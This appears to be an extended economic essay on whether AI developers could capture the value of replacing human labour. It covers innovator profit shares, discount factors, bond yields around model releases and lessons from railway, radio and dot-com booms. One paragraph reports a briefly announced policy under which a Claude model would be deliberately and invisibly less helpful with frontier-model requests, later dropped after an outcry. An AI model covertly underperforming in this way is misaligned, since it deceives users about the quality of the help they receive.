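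Another reader argued that once AGI automates labour, only capital will matter, so investors should do very well. The post's author agreed that owners of land or minerals would do well but said AI developers would not, for the same reason that the inventor of AGI earns nothing in Restrepo's model.

The most damaging reply was that AI companies could use AGI themselves before selling it. A developer might design drugs or run its own software businesses, and keep gains that would otherwise go to customers. Competition would still reduce those gains if rivals soon had equally good systems, but a patent or an established business can outlast the technical lead that produced it.

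### How much innovators usually keep

Historical evidence provides a check on these arguments. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of innovation since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators initially keep around 7 percent, but their share shrinks as others copy and improve on their work.

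Suppose an innovation produces the same benefit every year forever, and that the innovator's share starts at 7 percent and shrinks by 11 percent a year. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the innovator keeps

7% × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.11) = 2.2%

of the total value. The rates of 5 and 11 percent are only for illustration, but they show how the speed of copying can matter as much as the initial share.

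Nordhaus used a hypothetical example from the technology boom of the late 1990s to show how a company's value depends on the share of gains it keeps. He supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year, creating about $75 billion of extra benefit annually at first. If companies could keep 90 percent of such gains, their value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in share prices between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2 percent, it would rise by only about $150 billion. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) extended the estimates to individual industries and again found that innovators keep a minuscule fraction of the gains.

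The running example fits this record reasonably well. Buyers gain $33 trillion a year and the four developers together earn $1.34 trillion, so the developers keep about 4 percent of the combined amount. The comparison is loose, because Nordhaus measured the benefit to society as a whole, whereas much of the buyers' gain is money that used to go to workers. His figure is also an average over many industries and decades, and AI could be an exception if its inventors' work were unusually hard to copy.

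Innovators as a group can keep very little of the value they create while a few of them become immensely valuable. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, studied American shares from 1926 to 2016 in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* He found that about 4 percent of listed companies accounted for all the net wealth the stock market created beyond what Treasury bills would have earned. The rest together matched Treasury bills. An optimist about one AI developer can fairly say it might be in the 4 percent, but has to explain why it would be there rather than its rivals.

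### How a small lead could last

The best answer to that challenge is that the first company to automate AI research might keep widening its lead over its rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a final stage, "closing the loop", in which AI agents could build and train new models themselves. The company says that it hasn't reached this stage and that reaching it isn't inevitable. But its engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

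In a November video for investors, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, explained how research could turn into a cost advantage, according to a transcript published by the programmer Willison (2026). Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a developer do more with the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute to train needs only 25, and a second fourfold multiplier would reduce that to about 6. Brown said that rivals find this advantage hard to replicate, and that Claude may eventually discover multipliers entirely by itself. As an example of how AI already speeds up the work, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months.

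If a fourfold multiplier also applied to running the models, it could greatly increase the leader's profit. Suppose a piece of work costs rivals $1 and the leader 25 cents. The leader can charge just under $1, win every customer and keep a margin of about 75 percent. On $13.4 trillion of sales, that is $10 trillion a year, thirty times the profit in the running example. If no rival could do the work at any price, the leader could charge nearly the full wage.

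| Outcome for one developer | Revenue of the whole market | Margin | Market share | Profit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical products | $13.4 trillion | 0% | 25% | Nothing |
| Running example | $13.4 trillion | 10% | 25% | $0.34 trillion |
| Margins like business software | $13.4 trillion | 25% | 50% | $1.7 trillion |
| Costs a quarter of rivals' | $13.4 trillion | 75% | 100% | $10 trillion |
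| No rivals at all | $30 trillion | 95% | 100% | $28.5 trillion |

The owner's income comes close to the wages being replaced only in the last row. A labour-replacement valuation therefore depends on the usually unstated assumptions that one company has a permanent monopoly and that computing costs almost nothing.

Self-improvement alone wouldn't necessarily make a lead permanent. If each developer's progress depends only on how good its own AI already is, a follower three months behind reaches each stage three months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But the faster progress is, the larger the gap in capability that those three months represent. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 19 percent more capable than the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable, which could be enough to win nearly every customer.

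To lengthen its lead, the leader needs something the follower can't get at the same stage. It could use its early profits to buy up scarce chips, or keep its best discoveries secret. It could also stop rivals from using its best model for their own research. Anthropic briefly tried something like this in June 2026, when it announced that Claude Fable 5 would be deliberately and invisibly less helpful with requests to develop frontier language models. Willison reports that the company dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers.

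Other forces shorten the lead. Researchers change jobs, and competitors can train their models on a leader's outputs (distillation). If improvement eventually hits a limit set by chips or data, the follower reaches it three months later and the gap disappears. Rivals are also automating their own research. According to OpenAI figures that Willison describes, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

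The possibility still deserves serious weight, because AI research may speed up soon. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is at least a 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic's amended prospectus says the company may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, based on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models. Anthropic says that no current model has reached this threshold, but admits that it has failed to notice large accelerations promptly in the past.

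A prospectus is partly an advertisement, as IT之家 notes, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to sound close to a breakthrough. But the passage about acceleration appears among the risk factors, next to a warning that capabilities could improve faster than the company can make them safe. Anthropic also says it doesn't intend to let Claude design and build frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if this becomes possible. It could therefore lose the lead to a rival that doesn't limit itself in this way.

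### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The length of the lead is the most direct thing to watch. If AI does a growing share of research and open-weight models still arrive about three months behind, Graylin's case gets stronger. If the lag grows to a year or more, a small lead is becoming a lasting one. The time lag and the capability gap can move in different directions, so investors need to track both. They should also compare how well models do real jobs, because benchmark scores bunch together once most models can pass the test.

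A company's profit would also depend on who finds the next large efficiency gain and how long others take to match it. Brown's multipliers are a lasting advantage only if competitors don't discover the same ones. Eight times as much code is weak evidence of such an advantage, since a developer can write far more code without making better discoveries. Much stronger evidence would be a steady fall in the compute one company needs to reach a given level of performance, with no similar fall at its rivals.

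The difference would appear more slowly in profits. A lasting lead should let one developer raise its margins for several years while still spending heavily on research, and keep its customers when a rival releases a good model. Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter doesn't fit this pattern, but one quarter with unusually expensive computing isn't enough to rule out a lasting lead.

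A developer might have a decisive lead that doesn't show in its sales. It could keep its best system for its own research, or use it to enter other industries, and sell only an older version to the public. Prices and comparisons with open-weight models would then understate the lead, because they cover only what customers can buy. To detect the lead, outsiders would need to know how capable the unreleased systems are and how much of its compute the developer uses itself.

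## From future profit to a price today

In the cautious version of the running example, one developer earns an economic profit of $0.34 trillion a year. Its shareholders get this money only if AGI arrives, so they would spend it in an economy that AGI has already changed. By then, some might be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters, while others might have lost their jobs to AI and need the money badly. The profit's value today depends on which of these is closer to the truth, and a single discount rate can't capture the difference.

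### Pricing a payoff that arrives with AGI

Economists price an asset with the equation

price = E[m × x],

where x is what the asset pays in each possible future, and m is the stochastic discount factor, the weight an investor puts today on a dollar received in that future. E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by how likely they are.

The weight depends mainly on how well off the investor expects to be. In a common version of the theory, and leaving out impatience,

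m = (today's consumption / future consumption)^γ,

where γ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. With γ = 2, someone who expects to consume twice as much gives a future dollar a weight of only a quarter.

Suppose a share pays X in ten years if a particular AI developer succeeds, and nothing if it fails. A landlord and an accountant both put the chance of success at 40 percent. The landlord expects AI to cause a general boom that pushes up rents, and would be consuming 83 percent more, so m is 1/1.83², or about 0.3. The accountant expects to lose work to AI and live on 18 percent less, so m is 1/0.82², or about 1.5. The share is worth

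0.4 × 0.3 × X = 0.12X to the landlord, and
0.4 × 1.5 × X = 0.60X to the accountant.

The landlord and the accountant agree about the technology, the odds and the payoff, but the accountant would pay five times as much. The average payoff is only 0.4X, so the accountant accepts an average loss, as people do when they insure a house against fire. An ordinary discount rate would give the same prices only if the landlord used 12.8 percent a year and the accountant used minus 4 percent. An analyst who applies 10 percent to everything assumes, probably without noticing, that the typical shareholder is in roughly the landlord's position.

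If the two could trade, the accountant would buy shares from the landlord. With more shares, the accountant would have less to fear from AI and would value the next share less, while the landlord would value the remaining ones more. With enough trading, they would agree on a price in between. But the accountant can bid only with today's savings, so the market price also depends on how much money people like the accountant have.

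### Interest rates when investors expect to be rich

A safe bond pays the same amount in every future, so its price depends only on the average of m. If investors expect to be much richer, they put a low weight on future dollars, bonds are cheap and interest rates are high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to look for signs that markets expect transformative AI. Their starting point is the Ramsey rule,

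r = ρ + g / σ,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is people's willingness to move spending from one year to another (in the simple formula for m, it equals 1/γ). With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, their benchmark for AI that goes well, gives 31 percent.

The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In the Ramsey rule, this risk works like extra impatience, so a 1 percent chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the rate.

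This can greatly reduce a labour-replacement valuation. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 0.5, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 5 percent, the same rates that produced the $1,000 trillion total. If growth jumps to 30 percent, the interest rate rises to 61 percent, and the gap between growth and the interest rate widens from 3 points to 31. The present value of the same $30 trillion a year falls to about $97 trillion, even though the payments now grow fifteen times as fast. Growth never catches up with the discount rate here, so the value doesn't become infinite as it did in the simple formula.

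The result depends on σ. At 1, faster growth and higher interest rates cancel out, and above 1, faster growth makes the payments more valuable. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often assume a value below 1, while finance researchers typically assume one above it. So economists disagree about whether an AI boom should raise or lower the average share price. (One sentence in Chow and colleagues' draft reverses the condition for falling share prices, but the example that follows it is right.)

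Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts for up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. This supports the theory's prediction that rates rise with expected growth. But changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and expected growth in these countries was never close to 30 percent.

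The evidence on extinction is more indirect. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi, which lengthened life, led people to save more and spend more on education. Both results fit the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, although little research has examined how people respond when a whole population faces the danger together.

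The theory itself also has exceptions. Uncertainty makes people save more, which lowers interest rates. With σ at 0.5, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in annual growth lowers the rate by 8 points. Growth also has less effect on rates if people mostly care about how they compare with their neighbours, or if new products keep giving them good reasons to want more money.

In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether AI news could explain the rise in the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Most estimates of it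 for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around AI model releases, however, the changes in each of four estimates added up to a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and the central bank's meetings for none of it. AI could still have contributed, because investors also learn about it on other days, but Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

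### Why bond yields fall when new models come out

The method they applied to AI news builds on a more detailed study of the bond market, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026). The study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

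To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they found a result this extreme in about 4 percent of the sets when they used 15 trading days on either side of each date, and in 13 percent when they used 30. The evidence is therefore decent but not overwhelming. It is stronger for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI. Around the other 13, when forecasters pushed the date back, yields did not change significantly.

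This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if AI progress makes people expect faster growth. Using a simple model where everyone shares the same fortunes, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Multiplied by 30 releases, the drop is 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi also look for other explanations.

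A change in the odds of the extreme outcomes cannot explain all of the movement in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless in those outcomes, so a change in the odds would move both prices in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones.

The most important explanation for AI valuations is that AI affects people's fortunes differently. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy in which AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain his mechanism, AI moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds, like the accountant, may end up consuming less. In the same model,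 the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Someone who chose a low discount rate for AI shares because bond yields were low would therefore be badly wrong, since the right rate for shares in general would be above 20 percent.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, offers a more optimistic explanation for low interest rates. In his model, AI shifts income towards rich owners of capital, who save more of it, and their savings push rates down in the long run while wages still rise. But rates rise during the investment boom and fall only afterwards, so this doesn't obviously explain a drop within weeks of a new AI model's release. He also argues that a boom can leave useful capital behind even if shares were overpriced, which extends Pástor and Veronesi's work on why new-technology shares can soar and then fall.

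The bonds may also have become safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt. If markets fully took this into account, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, far more than they did around the releases. Kung and colleagues accept that Congress might give the windfall away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

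Another result fits the idea that it matters who gains. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on an early version of the bond study. Andrews and Farboodi report that it finds yields falling around closed releases but rising around open-weight ones. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, so that more people end up like the landlord. This is only a guess, since there were few releases and the open and closed models came from different companies.

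Companies' investment suggests that they have high expectations for AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that a boom big enough to justify what the largest American technology firms are investing would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. Together with the bond evidence, this suggests that investors take large effects from AI seriously. But neither result determines m, because the same fall in yields could come from pessimism about growth, an unequal boom or safer government debt.

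### AI shares as insurance against AI

The accountant's reason for buying AI shares has precedent in finance research. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) studied how innovation hurts existing workers and investors. New firms take profits from old ones, and older workers' skills lose value. People can't insure themselves by buying shares in these new firms, because many of them don't exist yet. The working-paper version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, used differences in consumption between generations of households to estimate the size of this risk, and found support for the model.

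Shares in fast-growing companies offer some protection, because they tend to do well when innovation hurts everyone else. Investors therefore pay higher prices for them and accept lower average returns.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies the idea to AI in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), most of which AI agents wrote from his outline. In his model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden jump in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share. The household then consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. With γ at 4, a dollar is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to the household as it would be without the jump.

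The jump raises total dividends by 50 percent and AI companies' share of them from 15 to 32 percent. AI companies' dividends therefore grow 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends grow by a fifth. Households bid up the price of AI shares because those shares pay out most when households most need money.

| Yearly chance of the jump | Chance that a jump causes extinction | AI share price, in years of dividends | Other share prices, in years of dividends |
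|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | None | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a yearly chance of only 1 percent, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. In this model, buyers pay more because they are afraid of AI, so the higher price doesn't require them to be excited about it.

The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size is much less so. In Chen's formulas, the price of AI shares becomes infinite once the yearly chance of a jump passes about 3 percent, because jumps can happen repeatedly and each one leaves the household a quarter poorer. The accountant's 40 percent chance over ten years is about 5 percent a year, so the model gives no finite price for it. Real households couldn't bid an infinite amount, because their savings are limited.

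The model also assumes that ordinary households set the price of public shares while the big winners hold private stakes that nobody else can buy. Chen says most of the extra value would disappear if households could buy those stakes. Anthropic's and SpaceX's share sales are a step in that direction, so they could reduce the insurance value of AI shares already on the market.

There is little direct evidence so far that fear of AI drives share prices. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but he accepts that faster earnings growth could explain part of the gap. If fear were driving prices, good news about AI progress might push AI shares up. Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic change around AI releases in either the S&P 500 or the share price of Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use. News may have leaked earlier,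 and more hopeful and more fearful investors may have offset each other, but the result still weakens the case for the theory.

AI shares are also only useful as insurance if they pay out. If competition leaves AI developers with almost no profit, their shares won't help an accountant who loses work to AI, however much the accountant needs the money. A high m multiplies the payoff, so it adds little when the payoff is close to zero. In Restrepo's model, where the income goes to the owners of computing power, shares in chips, data centres or power stations would be better protection. Land might be too, and Chow and colleagues point out that its value could soar if AI can replace workers but not land.

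### When the payoff is worthless to its owner

A developer can build AGI and still leave its shareholders with nothing. The clearest case is a catastrophe that kills everyone, which makes m zero because nobody is left to spend the money. Andrews and Farboodi point out that complete abundance would have the same effect on prices, because a dollar is worth nothing to someone who already has everything money can buy.

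Shareholders could also lose the money while they still want it. Chow and colleagues suggest that a government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or that the company might promise in advance to give away its profits above some limit. In either case, x falls to zero while m may stay high.

Suppose that the landlord and the accountant now look more closely at their 40 percent chance of success. They decide that 10 points of it would end in catastrophe and that in another 10 the government would take the company without paying for it. In the remaining 20, a special tax would take half of the payoff. The share is now worth

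0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5X = 0.03X to the landlord, and
0.2 × 1.5 × 0.5X = 0.15X to the accountant.

Both have lost three quarters of the value without changing their estimate of the developer's chance of success. They should make this adjustment only once. An investor who has already raised the discount rate to allow for extinction shouldn't also subtract the chance of extinction from the odds of a payoff.

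Taxes can also reduce the accountant's need for the payoff if the government gives the revenue to people who lost work. If m fell from 1.5 to 1, the share would be worth 0.10X.

In Chen's more dramatic example, an AI jump makes the economy ten times as large but halves the typical household's consumption. A 30 percent tax on AI owners' consumption would instead raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its earlier level, even with more than a quarter of the money wasted. With γ at 4, the jump multiplies the weight on a dollar by 16 without the tax and by less than 0.01 with it. The case for buying AI shares as insurance therefore depends heavily on governments doing little to help, but they are most likely to act when many voters have lost their jobs.

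A catastrophe can take away a shareholder's payoff, but it can't push the value of a share below zero. The share price doesn't include the harm to everyone else.

### What the running example is worth

The cautious example now has everything it needs except a date, a discount rate and a probability. Suppose that AGI profits start after ten years, with the first payment a year later, and then grow by 2 percent a year. Investors use a discount rate of 10 percent and see a 50 percent chance that all of this happens and that the shareholders get paid. The value today is

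0.5 × [0.34 / (0.10 − 0.02)] / 1.10^10 = 0.8 trillion dollars.

The calculation began at $1,000 trillion. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps all the earlier changes.

| Change to the calculation | Value today |
|---|---|
| Wages of $30 trillion a year, starting next year, discounted at 5 percent | $1,000 trillion |
| Count what customers pay for AI, $13.4 trillion a year | $447 trillion |
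| Count only the 10 percent that is economic profit | $45 trillion |
| Count one developer's quarter of the market | $11 trillion |
| Discount at 10 percent | $4.2 trillion |
| Wait ten years for AGI | $1.6 trillion |
| Allow a 50 percent chance that it pays | $0.8 trillion |

The final figure is less than a thousandth of the first. Counting only the money one company could keep cuts the total by a factor of about 90. The discount rate, the wait and the odds together cut it by a further factor of about 14.

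More favourable business assumptions give a much higher value. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers spend $67 trillion a year instead of $13.4 trillion. A developer with a 30 percent margin and 60 percent of the market would make a profit of about $12 trillion a year. With the same arrival date, discount rate and odds, that profit is worth about $29 trillion today.

The high value is 36 times the low one, because revenue is 5 times as large, the margin 3 times and the market share 2.4 times. Both calculations use the same $30 trillion of replaceable wages, so an investor who knows how much work AGI could do still knows little about what one developer is worth. The arrival date also matters less than the business assumptions. In the cautious case, AGI would be worth $1.3 trillion if it arrived in five years and $0.3 trillion if it arrived in twenty, a fourfold difference.

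The choice of shareholder matters about as much as the arrival date. Discounting at 10 percent for ten years is the same as using an m of 0.39, which is close to the landlord's 0.3. The following values use each person's own m for the first ten years and a 10 percent discount rate after that.

| Business assumptions | Landlord (m = 0.3) | 10 percent discount rate (m = 0.39) | Accountant (m = 1.5) |
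|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $0.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Favourable | $23 trillion | $29 trillion | $113 trillion |

The $113 trillion is unrealistic as a market price because it is about one and a half times the value of the whole American stock market, and people who fear for their jobs don't have that much to invest. Even $29 trillion may be too high, because the favourable case depends on the world becoming much richer. If shareholders' consumption doubled along with the economy, m would be about 0.25 with γ at 2, and the value would fall to about $19 trillion. The value would stay higher only if most shareholders did not share in that growth.

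The range also helps explain why the stock market might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The cautious case alone gives only $1.6 trillion, even if AGI is certain to pay. But an investor might see a 4 percent chance of the favourable case, in which one company dominates the market, and a 96 percent chance of the cautious one. The average is then about $2 trillion. Both cases leave out whatever a company earns in the ten years before AGI.

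## What earlier technology booms paid their investors

In the running example, a developer is worth 36 times as much in the favourable case as in the cautious one, even though the technology succeeds in both. Investors in earlier booms faced the same kind of uncertainty. Many who bought shares in railways, electricity, radio and the internet lost most of their money, although they were right that these technologies would change the economy.

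### British railways in the 1840s

British railways had revenue of about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. That would have been more than 10 percent of Britain's GDP, and as much as the national government collected in taxes. Investors and their critics argued about individual lines and about how to pay for construction, but hardly anyone calculated this total or asked whether the country could afford to use all the lines at once.

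| | What investors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the network | 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850 | 7,336 miles in 1852 |
| Revenue a year | About £60 million | £15 million in 1852 |
| Running costs | 40 percent of revenue | About 50 percent |
| Profit on capital | 10 percent | About 2.5 percent on the new lines |

The last figure follows from three fairly ordinary mistakes. The official forecasts promised a profit of only about 7 percent, which investors dismissed as too cautious. On a line expected to cost £100, a profit of £7 requires revenue of £11.67 if running costs take 40 percent. But construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue came in 30 to 40 percent too low, and running costs took half of it. The profit was therefore about

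0.5 × 0.65 × £11.67 = £3.80

on a line that had cost £150, or 2.5 percent. National totals give the same answer. Between 1845 and 1852, the capital invested in railways grew by £180 million and their yearly revenue by £8.9 million. If half of that extra revenue was profit, the new investment earned 2.5 percent, while government bonds paid about 3 percent with far less risk.

Investors spent £158 million on railways from 1845 to 1850. Spending peaked in 1847 at 7.3 percent of GDP. An index of railway shares fell by 64 percent between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë held shares originally priced at £50, which had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20 by the time she wrote about them in 1849.

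Ordinary shareholders bore most of these losses. Lenders to the railways almost always did well, as did holders of preference shares, which pay dividends before ordinary shares do, and owners of smaller lines that larger companies had bought or leased at high prices. Customers also gained from cheaper transport. Before the railways, carrying coal a dozen miles from the mine could double its price.

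The investors' expectations were roughly right, but about half a century early. By 1905 the railways had revenue of £109 million a year, and the network eventually reached about 24,000 miles. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a good normal return on shares in the 1840s, £109 million in 1905 was worth about £7.5 million in 1850.

### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

Investors in the 1920s correctly bet that electric power and radio would reach most homes and factories. The US census found a radio in about 40 percent of households in 1930 and in more than 80 percent in 1940. But shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the best-known radio company, lost well over 90 percent of their value between 1929 and 1932.

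The crash is harder to interpret than the railway one because the Great Depression hurt almost every business. Adjusted for inflation, share prices in general fell by 80 percent in the three years after their 1929 peak, according to a passage from The Economist quoted in Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). Much of the loss on radio and electricity shares therefore had little to do with mistakes about radio or electricity. There is some evidence that investors had been too optimistic about shares in general. Caballero cites research by De Long and Shleifer on closed-end funds, which are companies that only own other companies' shares. In the late 1920s, people paid more for some of these funds than the funds' holdings would have cost on the stock exchange.

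The power stations and radio transmitters still worked after the crash, and the households and factories that used them benefited most. Electricity companies would have struggled to keep most of the benefit even in good times, because state regulators limited what many of them could charge. In 1931, the economist John Maynard Keynes thought some of the construction of 1925 to 1929 had been ill-judged, but he had no doubt that the construction as a whole had enriched the world enormously.

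### The internet and telecoms around 2000

In October 1999, the 199 internet companies tracked by Morgan Stanley were worth a combined $450 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. They had total sales of $21 billion and losses of $6.2 billion. The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002.

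Telecoms companies had made a more expensive mistake, because they had built networks. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would grow more than twelvefold a year, but the true figure was closer to twofold. Over five years, the claimed rate would produce nearly 10,000 times as much traffic as the true one. Odlyzko estimates that companies spent around $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States and paid European governments a similar amount for mobile internet licences. WorldCom, Global Crossing and 360networks all went bankrupt, as FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* recounts.

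Graylin uses Cisco, which sold the equipment that directs internet traffic, as his main warning to AI investors. By his account, Cisco became the world's most valuable company in March 2000 at about $555 billion. Its shares then fell by 86 to 88 percent and didn't return to their peak until December 2025. He puts the lost value at $431 billion, but that is only 78 percent of $555 billion. He also writes that Cisco's revenue kept growing, but annual sales fell from about $22 billion to about $19 billion in the 2002 financial year before recovering.

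Cisco is a good example of how much the purchase price matters. The company went on to sell far more equipment than it had in 2000 and was profitable for most of the next 25 years. But by the time its share price recovered, someone who had bought at the 2000 peak had only their original stake plus some dividends, while someone who had earned 5 percent a year elsewhere would have had 3.5 times their money.

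Most of the gains went to people who used the internet and to companies that built on it later. American productivity growth, averaged over three years, rose from about 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004. New owners could also use the fibre already in the ground without having to earn back the cost of laying it.

### How shares can crash without foolish investors

Pástor and Veronesi offer an explanation in which nobody makes a mistake. It depends on two opposing effects of uncertainty on share prices.

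Suppose a small company uses a new technology, and its profits will either stay flat for 20 years or grow by 10 percent a year, with equal odds. Its profits will end up either unchanged or 6.7 times as large, an average of about 3.9 times. Certain growth of 5 percent a year would make them only 2.7 times as large. Uncertainty about growth makes the company more valuable because compounding adds more in the good case than it takes away in the bad one. While the technology is small, its failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth, so investors value a dollar the same in both cases.

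Now suppose the whole economy adopts the technology, so that everyone is richer if it works well and poorer if it disappoints. Let the weight on a dollar be 0.5 in the good case and 1.5 in the bad one, which average 1 and so leave the price of a safe bond unchanged. Ignoring interest, and measuring value in multiples of today's profits, the company is worth

0.5 × 1 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 3.9 before adoption, and
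0.5 × 0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 2.4 after it.

The price has fallen by more than a third, even though the odds and the profits are the same, because the company's shares now do badly when their owners most need the money.

In the full model, investors first try the technology on a small scale and learn how productive it is. Good news pushes the shares up, but it also makes wide adoption more likely, and eventually the added risk outweighs the higher expected profits. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories. The technology caught on in about 2 percent of them, and in those its shares typically soared and then crashed. Across all 50,000, investors earned on average the return they had expected, so the crash looks predictable only to someone who already knows which technologies succeeded.

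The internet boom fits this explanation well. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the Nasdaq's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the rest of the market, doubled from 1 to 2, as it should if the technology's risk was spreading to the whole economy. Productivity growth also sped up after 2002, which suggests that businesses were adopting the internet widely at about the time the shares hit bottom. A burst bubble could produce some of the same patterns, so the evidence doesn't rule out that investors were overexcited.

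British evidence is less favourable to the theory. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, built a daily index of share prices from 1843 to 1850 to test whether the growing chance of wide railway adoption explained the boom and crash, and found little evidence that it did. Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, reports that British bicycle shares rose by more than 200 percent in the late 1890s and then fell by more than 75 percent. This is also a problem for the theory, because it is hard to see how disappointing results from bicycles could have made the whole country poorer.

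Odlyzko has the better explanation for the 1840s. Investors could have worked out from public information that the railways would earn too little. The science writer Dionysius Lardner set out the main argument in a widely read survey in October 1846, yet investors kept building for years. Rational investors might still have lost money through bad luck, but they should have taken account of published calculations about their own investments.

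For AI, the theory implies that a fall in share prices, such as the one in autumn 2026, is weak evidence that the technology is failing and could even accompany success. This assumes that shareholders get richer when AI does well. If the typical shareholder is more like the accountant, who expects to lose work to AI, wide adoption makes the payoff more valuable instead of less.

### When a boom leaves something useful behind

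People often defend bubbles by pointing to what they leave behind, and the railways show that this defence can hold even when investors do badly. A normal 5 percent return on the £180 million of capital added between 1845 and 1852 would have been about £9 million a year, but the actual profit was about £4.5 million. Customers paid the new lines roughly £8.9 million a year. If the service was worth at least £13.4 million a year to them, half as much again as they paid, their gain covered the investors' £4.5 million shortfall and the country as a whole gained. The service seems quite likely to have been worth that much to people who had been paying double for coal.

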